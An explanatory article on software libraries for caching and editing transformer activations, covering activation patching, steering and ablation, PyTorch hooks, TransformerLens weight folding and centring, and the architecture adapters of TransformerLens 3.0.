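# Libraries for caching and editing transformer activations, and their limits on models too large for one GPU

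## What do researchers do with activations, and why do they need a library?

Libraries for caching and editing activations are software packages that let a researcher read, store and change the numbers inside a language model while it runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a given input, using weights that were fixed in training and don't change with the prompt. Most activations stay in memory only until the next step has used them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations, so they need to read or save activations before they are lost. Often they also need to change them and let the run continue.

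TransformerLens, nnsight, nnterp, pyvene and Penzai are open-source packages for this work, and newer plugins offer similar functions in vLLM, an engine for running models at high throughput. All need a copy of the model's weights, so in practice researchers use them on open-weight models such as GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. The earlier designs also assume that the whole model fits on one graphics processor (GPU), but the largest open models no longer fit.

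### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model from prompt to prediction. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each. In a decoder-only transformer, the design of GPT-2, Llama and nearly every other current language model, these vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each token's vector, and researchers call this running total the token's residual stream.

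Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Information moves between tokens only in the attention block. Each of its heads computes, for every token, a set of attention probabilities over that token and the ones before it, and uses them to average vectors derived from those positions. The MLP block works on each token separately. In the common arrangement, which some model families vary, the residual stream x changes twice on its way through a layer:

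x ← x + attention(norm(x))
x ← x + MLP(norm(x))

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the model applies a final normalization and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses the logits at the last position to predict the next token.

Software usually runs several prompts together, so the residual stream at any layer is a tensor (an array of numbers) of shape [batch, position, width], whose indices specify the prompt, the token and the coordinate of the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, two twelve-token prompts produce a tensor of shape [2, 12, 4096] after each layer. Editing an activation means overwriting the corresponding slice of this tensor.

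### Caching, steering, ablation and patching

Caching means storing activations under names during a forward pass. Researchers use it to study what information a given place in the model holds. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) used *Murano*, a framework for chaining operations of this kind, to repeat a known experiment on truth in LLaMA-2-13B. They cached the residual stream at layer 14 for the last token of many true and false statements, then subtracted the mean over the false statements from the mean over the true ones. The resulting vector points from "false" towards "true". So far this is a correlation, because a cache doesn't show whether later layers use that vector.

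A cache is also enough for the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream of a middle layer. The result ranks vocabulary tokens by how likely the model would be to predict them if it stopped at that layer.

In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to an activation during the run and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Bayat Makou and colleagues added their truth vector to false statements at the two positions around the final full stop, in layers 8 to 14. The shift covered 0.88 of the original gap between the model's scores for the words TRUE and FALSE, and subtracting the vector from true statements covered 0.98. Marks and Tegmark, who first ran the experiment, had found 0.85 and 0.97. These results suggest that later layers use this direction, at least for statements of the type tested.

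To ablate an activation, a researcher overwrites it with zeros, or with its mean over a dataset, and checks whether the model's behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a model. Their larger complaint is that ablation is imprecise. While a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location. Ablating an activation does damage if any of these facts matters, but the researcher can't tell from the damage which one it was.

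Ablation can also miss a component that other evidence marks as important. In GPT-2 small, Bayat Makou and colleagues studied sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. When they replaced one head's output at a time with its output on an altered prompt, the score fell most for three heads that an earlier study had singled out. Yet when they ablated all three with mean values, the score rose from 3.484 to 3.520. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when the usual heads are disabled and could hide part of the loss. But in the measurements they cite, backup heads compensate for only about 70% of the loss, so they would not by themselves explain why the score didn't fall.

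Activation patching is the more precise tool. It replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another input, and it asks whether that activation carries the difference between the two inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break it into three forward passes:

1. Run the clean prompt, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in", and cache the activations.
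2. Run a corrupted prompt, for example "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one activation restored from the cache.

They recommend measuring the effect by logit difference. With LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"), the effect of a patch is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the clean answer completely.

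The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where it handles the language. The direction of patching also matters. Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. Suppose a component needs correct input from both A and B. Restoring only A has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If the component needs only one correct input, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect. A researcher who runs only one of the two experiments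 can therefore overlook a component that matters.

In exploratory work, researchers usually sweep patches over layers, positions and components. For a twelve-token prompt in a 32-layer model, a sweep over the residual stream alone takes 384 patched runs.

### How a forward hook works

PyTorch, the framework in which most open models are written, provides forward hooks as a general way to reach activations. It represents a network as nested modules: the model is a module, and so are each layer inside it and the attention and MLP blocks inside each layer. Each module has a function called forward() that does its computation. A forward hook is a function the researcher writes, which PyTorch calls just after forward() finishes. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026; notes for version 2.14, last updated on 12 May 2026) explains that hooks work on modules somebody else wrote, with no change to their code.

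1. The researcher writes a function with three arguments: the module, its inputs and its output.
2. The researcher attaches the function to a module with register_forward_hook, which returns a handle.
3. During the forward pass the surrounding code calls the module. The call goes to a method named \_\_call\_\_, which runs any hooks that come before the computation, then forward(), then the forward hooks. Code that calls forward() directly skips the hooks.
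4. If the hook returns a value, PyTorch puts that value in place of the module's output, and the rest of the pass uses it. If the hook returns nothing, the original output goes on. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, sets out this order.
5. The researcher calls remove() on the handle to detach the hook.

A hook that returns nothing can still change the run, because it receives the output tensor itself and can overwrite numbers in it.

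### The Colosseum and the Louvre

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, the paper that introduced nnsight, print a complete patching experiment that uses only plain hooks. The model is Llama-3.1-8B, loaded through Transformers, the library in which the company Hugging Face publishes standard code for open models. One prompt is "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and the other is the same sentence about the Louvre. Slightly rewritten, the core of it is this:

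```
def patch(module, args, output):
    hidden = output[0]                  # [batch, position, width]
    hidden[1, 6, :] = hidden[0, 5, :]   # Colosseum row into Louvre row

handle = model.model.layers[5].register_forward_hook(patch)
result = model(**inputs)
handle.remove()
```

Both prompts go through the model in one batch, with the Colosseum prompt as row 0 and the Louvre prompt as row 1. After layer 5 (the sixth layer, counting from zero), the hook copies one vector of 4,096 numbers from row 0 to row 1. Because both prompts' activations are available at that point, this takes one forward pass instead of several and needs no cache. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that the model's answer for the Louvre changes from Paris to Rome.

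Patching one vector early in the network is evidently enough to change the country the model gives for a museum. *PatchLens* (2026), which describes a teaching tool for patching, cautions that a single successful patch doesn't show that the model stores the museum's location only there, or that the same place in the network matters for other pairs of prompts.

### Where the plain version breaks

The path model.model.layers is correct for Llama, but in GPT-2 the list of layers is at model.transformer.h, and the attention block is called attn instead of self_attn. The library *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) gives modules common names across model families. Without it, according to Dumas, researchers have to either accept one tool's limitations or maintain parallel code for different architectures.

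The expression output[0] is riskier. It assumes that a layer returns a tuple, a Python container whose first item is the activation tensor. Dumas reports that Llama and Qwen layers have returned the bare tensor since version 4.54 of Transformers, and that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. (The stable release was 5.14.0 by late August 2026, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *BERT*.) With a bare tensor, output[0] is the first prompt in the batch and has only two dimensions, position and width. The code above would stop with an error because it supplies three indices. But many programmers would leave out the final colon, which makes no difference to a three-dimensional tensor. The line hidden[1, 6] = hidden[0, 5] would then run without an error and copy a single number within the Colosseum prompt. The Louvre row would be unchanged, the model would answer Paris,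 and the researcher might well conclude that layer 5 plays no part.

The printed example gets at least one token position wrong. The two landmarks can have different numbers of tokens, so the tokenizer pads the shorter prompt, here on the left. Both prompts end in the same words, "is located in the city of", so after left padding the last tokens of "Colosseum" and "Louvre" must have the same index. The code describes both positions as the last token of the subject but uses 5 for one and 6 for the other. *PatchLens* places "um", the end of "Colosseum", at position 5 for Llama 3.1, which suggests that 5 is right and that position 6 in the Louvre row holds the word "is". If so, the patch still shows that the Colosseum vector can change the answer, but it inserts that vector one word later than intended. The nnsight version of the same experiment, printed next to it, uses the same two numbers,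 so using a library doesn't prevent this mistake. Zhang and Nanda avoid the problem by pairing prompts of equal token length.

If the forward pass fails, for example because it runs out of memory, Python never reaches handle.remove() on the last line, and the hook stays on the model. In a notebook, the model stays loaded between experiments, so the next run will be patched even if it is meant to be untouched. Running the cell again attaches a second hook. That is harmless for this patch, but a second steering hook would add its vector again. Careful code can guarantee that the hook is removed. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, nnsight attaches and removes the hooks itself around a trace, a block of user code that runs in step with the forward pass. Other libraries leave more to the user. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) lists the need to manage the global state of hooks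 as one of the drawbacks of TransformerLens.

PyTorch calls hooks at module boundaries, so even careful use of them cannot capture quantities that never cross one. A small network in PyTorch's notes applies a plain function, F.relu, between two modules. The function has no module of its own, but its result can be read as the input of the next module. Attention probabilities are harder to reach because they are computed inside the forward() function of the attention block, which passes on only the averaged vectors. To expose them, nnterp has to switch the model to a slower implementation of attention and access the variables of the running function. Dumas warns that this method may break if Hugging Face renames a variable. In November 2025, support for attention probabilities was still unfinished for four of the model classes he lists, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS. TransformerLens avoids the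 problem by rewriting the models with a hook point at each quantity of interest.

### What Hugging Face already returns

Some studies need none of this. If the user sets output_hidden_states=True, Hugging Face's Transformers library returns the outputs of the embedding step and every layer, each with shape [batch, position, width]. For Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 33 tensors. Another option, output_attentions, returns each layer's attention probabilities with shape [batch, head, position, position], according to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*. The first option would have been enough for the caching half of the truth experiment.

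This option doesn't return the separate contributions of attention and the MLP. Subtracting one layer's output from the next layer's gives only their sum, and the outputs of individual heads are missing. The option also can't change activations, because it returns the tensors after the forward pass is over. Patching, ablation and steering all need code that runs during the pass.

Plain hooks remain a reasonable choice for that code if the study stays within one family of models. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a patching study of four sizes of Qwen3 that used register_forward_hook throughout and covered every layer, three components and 215 test cases. According to its appendix, the study used neither TransformerLens nor nnsight so that the same code would work on any Llama-like model from Hugging Face without a rewrite. It patched only whole module outputs and used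 the same module names throughout, so it avoided most of the obstacles above. A study that compared families or worked on attention probabilities would have encountered them.

### The origin of TransformerLens

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, which later papers date to 2022, after he had left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried to do research on his own. In an early version of its documentation, he recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" because there was excellent software for using and training models but very little for examining their internals. He took the core features from Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool by Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah, and aimed above all to keep the time between an idea and its result short. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garcon as giving researchers access to large models on a remote cluster. Nanda, by contrast,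 told his users that many important open problems needed only a small model in a notebook on Colab, Google's free browser-based programming environment.

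## What does TransformerLens gain and lose by rewriting each model?

In versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens, the main class was HookedTransformer, a complete transformer that the library's developers wrote themselves. It loaded GPT-2's trained weights but ran none of Hugging Face's GPT-2 code. Llama and Mistral ran through the same class, with settings for the type of normalization, positional encoding and MLP. Because the developers controlled the whole forward pass, they could put a hook point wherever a researcher might want one, but they had to reproduce each new model family exactly.

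To load a model, the function from_pretrained fetches the Hugging Face weights, then renames and reshapes them to fit HookedTransformer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its residual stream is 768 numbers wide. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares queries with keys to get attention probabilities, then uses those probabilities to average the values. In each layer, Hugging Face's code for GPT-2 computes the queries, keys and values of all heads with one large matrix. HookedTransformer instead uses three tensors of shape [12, 768, 64], so a researcher can select each head's matrices by the head's number.

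This layout is useful even without running a prompt. According to TransformerLens' reference page for the class, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, model.W_V returns the value matrices of all layers and heads in one tensor. model.W_O does the same for the matrices that carry each head's result back to the residual stream. The product of a head's two matrices describes what the head would write for anything it attends to, and the same code computes this product for every supported model family.

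### A module that does nothing

HookedTransformer gives the attention probabilities the module boundary that they lack in Hugging Face's code. Its hook points belong to a class called HookPoint, which TransformerLens' *The Hook System* defines as a PyTorch identity module at a named position. An identity module returns whatever it receives. Simplified, and without the mask that hides later tokens, the middle of the attention block looks like this:

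```
scores  = hook_attn_scores(q @ k.T / sqrt(d_head))
pattern = hook_pattern(softmax(scores))
z       = hook_z(pattern @ v)
```

With no hooks attached, the three hook points don't affect the result. An ordinary forward hook attached to hook_pattern receives the attention probabilities of every head. If the hook returns different probabilities, the next line uses those to average the values. A researcher could, for instance, make one head attend only to the first token and see how the prediction changes.

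The queries, keys and values have their own hook points. Each head's separate contribution to the residual stream has one too, but HookedTransformer computes it only if the user asks. For GPT-2 small, these contributions contain twelve times as many numbers as the residual stream at the same layer. They can easily use up a GPU's memory, according to a comment in the source code reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026).

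### Reading and editing GPT-2 small

The function run_with_cache runs the model once and returns the logits together with an activation cache:

```
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The quick brown fox")
pattern = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"]
```

The logits have shape [1, 5, 50257], for one prompt, five positions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The cache works like a dictionary, and for the first layer it includes these entries:

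| Name | Content | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| blocks.0.hook_resid_pre | residual stream entering the layer | [1, 5, 768] |
| blocks.0.attn.hook_q (also hook_k, hook_v) | queries, keys or values of each head | [1, 5, 12, 64] |
| blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern | attention probabilities | [1, 12, 5, 5] |
| blocks.0.attn.hook_z | averaged values of each head | [1, 5, 12, 64] |
| blocks.0.mlp.hook_pre | hidden layer of the MLP, before its nonlinear function | [1, 5, 3072] |
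| blocks.0.hook_resid_post | residual stream leaving the layer | [1, 5, 768] |

By default, TransformerLens puts a beginning-of-sequence token in front of text, even for models such as GPT-2 that were trained without one. "The quick brown fox" therefore takes up five positions, although the text itself has four tokens. According to the reference page, the token is added because heads often use the first position as a resting place and so lose information about the token there. Hugging Face's tokenizer for GPT-2 adds no such token, so position numbers in the two libraries differ by one unless the user passes `prepend_bos=False` to TransformerLens.

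Studies often don't need to cache every activation. The names_filter argument limits the cache to chosen hook points, and stop_at_layer ends the forward pass early if the later layers aren't needed.

To change an activation, the researcher writes a function and passes it to run_with_hooks with the name of a hook point. This one ablates head 3 in layer 5, counting from zero:

```
def zero_head(z, hook):
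    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    "The quick brown fox",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", zero_head)],
)
```

The function receives the tensor itself, with dimensions in the same order for every model family, which avoids the confusion over `output[0]` that broke so many plain hooks. The second argument is the hook point, whose name is `hook.name`. Activation patching changes only one line, which becomes `z[:, :, 3, :] = clean_cache[hook.name][:, :, 3, :]`, where `clean_cache` holds the activations of a clean prompt with the same number of tokens. The same function works in any layer.

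After the run, run_with_hooks removes its hooks, which users of plain PyTorch have to do themselves. Hooks on the backward pass are an exception, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module*. They have to stay attached until the user has called loss.backward(), so the user must turn off automatic removal and clear them by hand.

### How loading changes the weights

By default, from_pretrained also changes the weights to make the model easier to analyse. The predictions stay the same, apart from rounding, but some activations change. Most of the weight changes deal with the normalization before every attention and MLP block.

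GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias:

x̂ = (x − mean(x)) / std(x)
LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ x̂ + b

Here ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The result goes straight into a linear layer with matrix W and bias c. Folding merges the two steps:

W(g ⊙ x̂ + b) + c = (W diag(g)) x̂ + (Wb + c)

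where diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. TransformerLens stores W diag(g) as the new matrix and Wb + c as the new bias, and drops g and b. It does this for the query, key and value matrices, for the matrices that read into the MLP, and for the unembedding.

Without folding, some common calculations go wrong. For example, a researcher might use the vector for "Paris" in the unembedding matrix as the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "Paris". In the original model, that direction is somewhat wrong because g rescales every coordinate before the matrix applies. After folding, the matrix already contains g. The division by the standard deviation remains, because it isn't linear and no matrix can absorb it. *Further comments*, the library's notes on these derivations, suggests treating the standard deviation as a constant in most cases, but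 not when the activations under study make up a good part of the residual stream's length.

The second change centres the weights that write to the residual stream. If a block adds the same number m to all 768 coordinates, their mean rises by m, and the next LayerNorm subtracts it again:

LayerNorm(x + m·1) = LayerNorm(x)

where 1 is the vector of all ones. Since every block and the unembedding read the stream through a LayerNorm, nothing in the model can react to the mean. TransformerLens therefore subtracts the mean from everything that a matrix or bias could write, in the embeddings, the attention blocks and the MLP blocks. The residual stream in the altered model equals the original one minus its mean. For the same reason, folding also centres the matrices that read from the stream: the coordinates of x̂ sum to zero, so a constant added to a row of the matrix makes no difference.

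Llama, Qwen and Mistral use RMSNorm, which divides by the root of the mean square and doesn't subtract the mean:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √mean(x²)

Centring would alter these models' predictions. With g set to 1, RMSNorm turns the vector (5, 1) into about (1.39, 0.28), but the centred vector (2, −2) into (1, −1). The loading code, reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, checks the normalization type and skips centring with a warning. It also skips centring for some older models that use LayerNorm in their layers but RMSNorm before the unembedding. According to a comment in the code, this mixture came from a "dumb bug" in the script that trained them. Folding g still works for RMSNorm, which has no b.

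The third change centres the unembedding matrix, so that the logits at each position average zero over the vocabulary. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, ignores a constant shift because the factor e^k cancels:

e^(zᵢ + k) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + k) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

A component that raises every logit equally has no effect on the prediction, and after this change it no longer appears to contribute. The change also preserves the logit difference that Zhang and Nanda recommend for patching, because the shift cancels in the subtraction. Raw logits will differ from Hugging Face's even if the conversion is perfect, so it is better to compare log probabilities.

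A fourth default changes the value biases. A head's attention probabilities sum to 1, so a bias that is the same for every value vector passes through the weighted average unchanged and adds the same constant to the layer's output on every prompt. TransformerLens moves these constants into the layer's output bias and sets the value biases to zero.

### An example with two numbers

In a small example, a model's residual stream has two coordinates and its vocabulary has two tokens. At the last position, the stream is (5, 1). The final LayerNorm has g = (2, 0.5) and b = 0, and the unembedding matrix has rows (3, 2) and (2, 2).

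In the original model, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so x̂ = (1, −1). Multiplying by g gives (2, −0.5), and the logits are 5 and 3. The first token gets a probability of 0.88.

In the altered model, the stream holds (2, −2), which again gives x̂ = (1, −1). Folding turns the rows of the unembedding matrix into (6, 1) and (4, 1), and the two centring steps then change them to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The logits are now 1 and −1, which still differ by 2, so the probability is again 0.88.

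The same prediction has therefore come from a stream of (5, 1) in the original model and (2, −2) in the altered one. This difference can affect a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. A probe that scores a vector by its first coordinate gives 5 in the original model and 2 in the altered one, so if it was trained in the altered model with a threshold of 3, its classification changes when it is moved to the original. A probe with weights (0.5, −0.5) scores 2 in both. In general, the score shifts by the mean of the stream times the sum of the probe's weights, so a user can make a probe from the altered model work in the original by first subtracting the mean from each activation vector.

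Steering vectors are less fragile as long as nobody rescales them. For example, if the average difference between two groups of prompts is (4, 2) in the original model, it is (1, −1) in the altered one. Adding these vectors to the original stream of (5, 1) gives (9, 3) and (6, 0), and both become (3, −3) once LayerNorm subtracts the mean. But if the researcher first scales both vectors to length 1, as is common when comparing strengths, the part left after LayerNorm subtracts the mean is about three times as large for the altered model's vector. A steering coefficient tuned on one version would then be far too large or too small on the other.

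These are the differences for two well-known families under the version 2 defaults, leaving rounding aside:

| Quantity | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, and what each block adds to it | loses its mean | unchanged |
| Normalized vector entering a block | lacks g and b | lacks g |
| Queries, keys and attention probabilities | unchanged | unchanged |
| Values, and their averages at hook_z | lack a constant part | unchanged |
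| Hidden layer of the MLP | unchanged | unchanged |
| Logits | shifted by a constant at each position | shifted by a constant at each position |
| Output probabilities | unchanged | unchanged |

Vectors from a Llama model's residual stream carry over without adjustment, so the truth vector from LLaMA-2-13B would be the same with or without the default changes. Vectors taken just after a normalization step don't carry over for either family, because g scales each coordinate by a different amount.

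The fourth row affects the ablation in the code above. Setting hook_z to zero for one head of the original GPT-2 removes the head's whole output, including its constant part. In the altered model, that constant is already in the layer's output bias, so the ablation doesn't remove it, and the two models can give different results. Replacing hook_z with its mean over a dataset gives the same result in both models. This is an example of Heimersheim and Nanda's point that zero has no special meaning inside a model.

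Packages built around TransformerLens have had to account for these defaults. The tutorial for Tuned Lens, a refinement of the logit lens, loads GPT-2 with fold_ln=False because the tool applies the final LayerNorm itself. With folding on, g would act twice, and the first token's probability in the two-number example would be 0.92 instead of 0.88. SAELens is a library for training sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of features. Its guide, Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, says it is often best to turn off the centring of writing weights.

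Users can turn off each change separately, or turn them all off by loading the model with from_pretrained_no_processing. The second option is recommended in the loading code for any model in reduced precision. The equations above assume exact arithmetic, but with 16-bit numbers each altered weight has to be rounded again. The code skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. Mixtral is one of these models and also has RMSNorm, so the defaults change little beyond centring its unembedding. Because the defaults make different changes to GPT-2, Llama and Mixtral, a paper that reports vectors or raw logits should state which changes were active.

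In version 3.0, TransformerBridge, the new way to load models, leaves the Hugging Face weights unchanged unless the user asks for the processing that version 2 applied by default. Someone who moves an analysis from version 2 to version 3 without noticing this may get different activations from the same prompt.

### The work of keeping up

Jonah Larson, the primary maintainer since February 2026, calls the single implementation "a beautiful design in theory" because researchers could write their analysis code once and use it everywhere. In practice, adding new models was the biggest difficulty of versions 1 and 2, according to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). Each architecture took significant work, and any divergence from Hugging Face's version was a potential bug. Support lagged behind the field while requests for specific models piled up. At its release in spring 2024, version 2.0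 supported roughly two dozen model families.

The attention code shows the kind of work that rewriting each model involves. Most models that normalize queries and keys before comparing them do so separately for each head, but OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and OLMoE normalize the full vector before splitting it into heads. The shared code therefore checks for these three by name and rearranges their tensors. Gemma 3 required another branch because it encodes token positions with one constant in the layers that attend only to nearby tokens and another in the layers that attend to the whole text. A mistake in such a branch might not cause an error message. The model could still write fluent text while its activations differ from the original's, so the researcher would be studying a slightly different network.

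Two correct implementations of the same formula can produce different numbers, because computers round after each operation and the order of operations affects the result. TransformerLens' *Releases* says one 2.x version greatly improved "model implementation accuracy", and most of the edits listed under it remove einsum, a general function for multiplying tensors. A comment in the attention code says that PyTorch's F.linear matches Hugging Face exactly. But F.linear has a bug on Apple's graphics processors in PyTorch 2.8, so the developers added a second method for those machines.

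Such differences are usually tiny, but mixture-of-experts models can magnify them. If rounding changes which expert is chosen for a token, a different MLP processes that token. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the logit errors had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in a test on Mixtral in half precision. That is small compared with the logit differences of several units in a typical patching experiment, but it is an overall figure, so errors on single tokens could be larger.

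Meyer, Larson's predecessor, had already seen most of this. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, he named two main problems with new models. Many people didn't know how to add one, and it was hard to ensure that the logits matched Hugging Face's. He planned a tool that would compute the logits for each submission so that contributors could prove the match. The existing tests covered the smaller models in each family, but even the smallest Llama model had 7 billion parameters, which made routine testing difficult. The best alternative Meyer could suggest was to test a small copy with random weights. This would check the code for consistency, though he admitted it would be less accurate than testing the full model.

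Researchers studying models outside the supported families had to convert the models themselves. TransformerLens was made for models that generate text, so *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a package that converts several search architectures to the same kind of hooked implementation. Search models score how well a document fits a query. With the converted models, the researchers could patch individual heads. They found that a cross-encoder, which reads the query and document together, has several heads that respond consistently when a query term is added to a document. In bi-encoders, which read the two separately, no single head stood out.

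GPT-2 and other established models have already been converted, so researchers can use HookedTransformer to access quantities that plain hooks can't reach. To study a newly released model, they have to either write the conversion code or wait for the maintainers to do it. Meyer expected this problem to grow as more models became available, and one of the ideas he listed was a general wrapper around Hugging Face's own implementation. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, adopted this approach. HookedTransformer still works in all 3.x releases, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* marks it as deprecated and due for removal in the next major version.

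## What changes when a library wraps the original model code?

In TransformerLens 3.0, the TransformerBridge class loads Hugging Face's own model and uses Hugging Face's code to run the forward pass. The developers now write an architecture adapter for each model family, such as Llama or GPT-2, instead of rewriting the model. The adapter describes how the family's module names and shapes map to TransformerLens' common ones. The bridge wraps every mapped module and adds hook points at its input and output.

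For the user, little changes apart from the loading call and the names:

```
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The quick brown fox")
resid = cache["blocks.0.hook_in"]
```

Hook names now consist of a component followed by `hook_in` or `hook_out`. The residual stream entering the first layer is at `blocks.0.hook_in` instead of `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, and that layer's queries are at `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out`.

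### An adapter for Llama

TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* describes an adapter as a Python class made up of settings, a map of components and rules for reshaping weights.

Llama's settings record its use of RMSNorm, a gated MLP and rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. They also give the number of key-value heads, because in many Llama models several query heads share one key head and one value head. Another setting holds the attribute name of epsilon, the tiny constant that prevents division by zero in the normalization. The attribute is variance_epsilon in Llama's code, but rms_norm_eps or eps in models that otherwise look identical.

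The component map pairs each common name with a Hugging Face path. These are the main entries for two families, from TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*:

| Common name | Llama | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| embed | model.embed_tokens | transformer.wte |
| blocks | model.layers | transformer.h |
| ln1, ln2 | input_layernorm, post_attention_layernorm | ln_1, ln_2 |
| attn | self_attn | attn |
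| q, k, v | q_proj, k_proj, v_proj | all in c_attn |
| mlp: in, out | up_proj, down_proj | c_fc, c_proj |
| ln_final | model.norm | transformer.ln_f |
| unembed | lm_head | lm_head |

Each entry also specifies the wrapper type. The wrapper for Llama's self_attn passes on position embeddings, and the one for GPT-2's attn splits a combined matrix.

The reshaping rules give researchers the same weight layout as in version 2, with one matrix per head. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, q_proj changes from [4096, 4096] to [32, 4096, 128] and k_proj from [1024, 4096] to [8, 4096, 128]. If the developer forgets to specify the number of key-value heads, the code reshapes the keys as if there were 32 heads, and verification stops with a cryptic shape error.

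Llama needs one more function, which connects the model's rotary module to every attention wrapper. Finally, the developer registers the adapter under Hugging Face's name for the model class. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how developers can also ship an adapter in a separate package, which lets a group with its own architecture add support without waiting for the maintainers.

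Writing an adapter takes far less work than writing a new forward pass, and much of that work is repetitive. In April 2026 Larson was building a tool to have the language model Claude draft adapters from a Hugging Face architecture name. By September, TransformerLens commit messages listed Claude Fable 5 as co-author of a batch of adapters, including those for MiniMax-M2 and a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.5.

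### Supported and verified models

At release, version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models, or almost 190 models per architecture, so most of the models must be other sizes and fine-tuned versions of the same designs. A model counts as supported if its Hugging Face class has an adapter. A script collects such models from Hugging Face's site if they have a minimum number of downloads, so a model can be listed without anyone having run it.

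Verification is a separate matter. The function check_model_support returns one value for "supported" and another for "verified", according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. To verify a model, a developer runs a program called verify_models, whose main phases appear in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module*:

1. Compare the bridge with the plain Hugging Face model.
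2. Compare it with HookedTransformer, using unprocessed weights on both sides.
3. Repeat that comparison with folded and centred weights.
4. Let the model write text and score its legibility with GPT-2 Medium.

HookedTransformer never supported many of the newer families, so the standard command for new adapters doesn't use it as a reference. Phases 2 and 3 then test whether hooks fire, gradients flow and weight processing works.

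Each model gets status 1 if it passed, 2 if the program skipped it (usually for lack of memory) and 3 if it failed. In the commit messages, 0 means that a model is listed but not yet tested. Because the guide recommends testing up to five small models per family, preferably with no more than 7 billion parameters, large models can stay at 0. The developers tested the adapter for MiniMax-M2, which has over 100 billion parameters, on a tiny model with random weights. The logits matched Hugging Face's exactly, and the developers listed the real models with status 0. This kind of test, which Meyer had proposed for version 2, can miss a setting that only the full model uses.

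A low text score in phase 4 doesn't necessarily mean the adapter is faulty. M2M100, a translation model from Meta, scored 38.6 even though its output matched Hugging Face's token for token. The model needs a token that names the target language, and the test doesn't supply one. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* notes that the test also covers only English. Phase 1 matters more than phase 4 for research on activations.

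### Old weights, old names

The bridge keeps the raw weights by default, so a steering vector or probe made with it should also work in the plain Hugging Face model. Calling enable_compatibility_mode() applies version 2's folding and centring, which researchers need for older analysis code written for processed weights, such as code that splits a logit into contributions from individual heads. The call changes the weights in place, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*. A second call would process them again, and restoring the raw weights requires reloading the model.

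Compatibility mode also affects hook names. Larson promised in his release note that the old names would keep working through an alias layer, but according to the later documentation, they work only after the user enables compatibility mode. With no_processing=True, the user gets the old names and keeps the raw weights.

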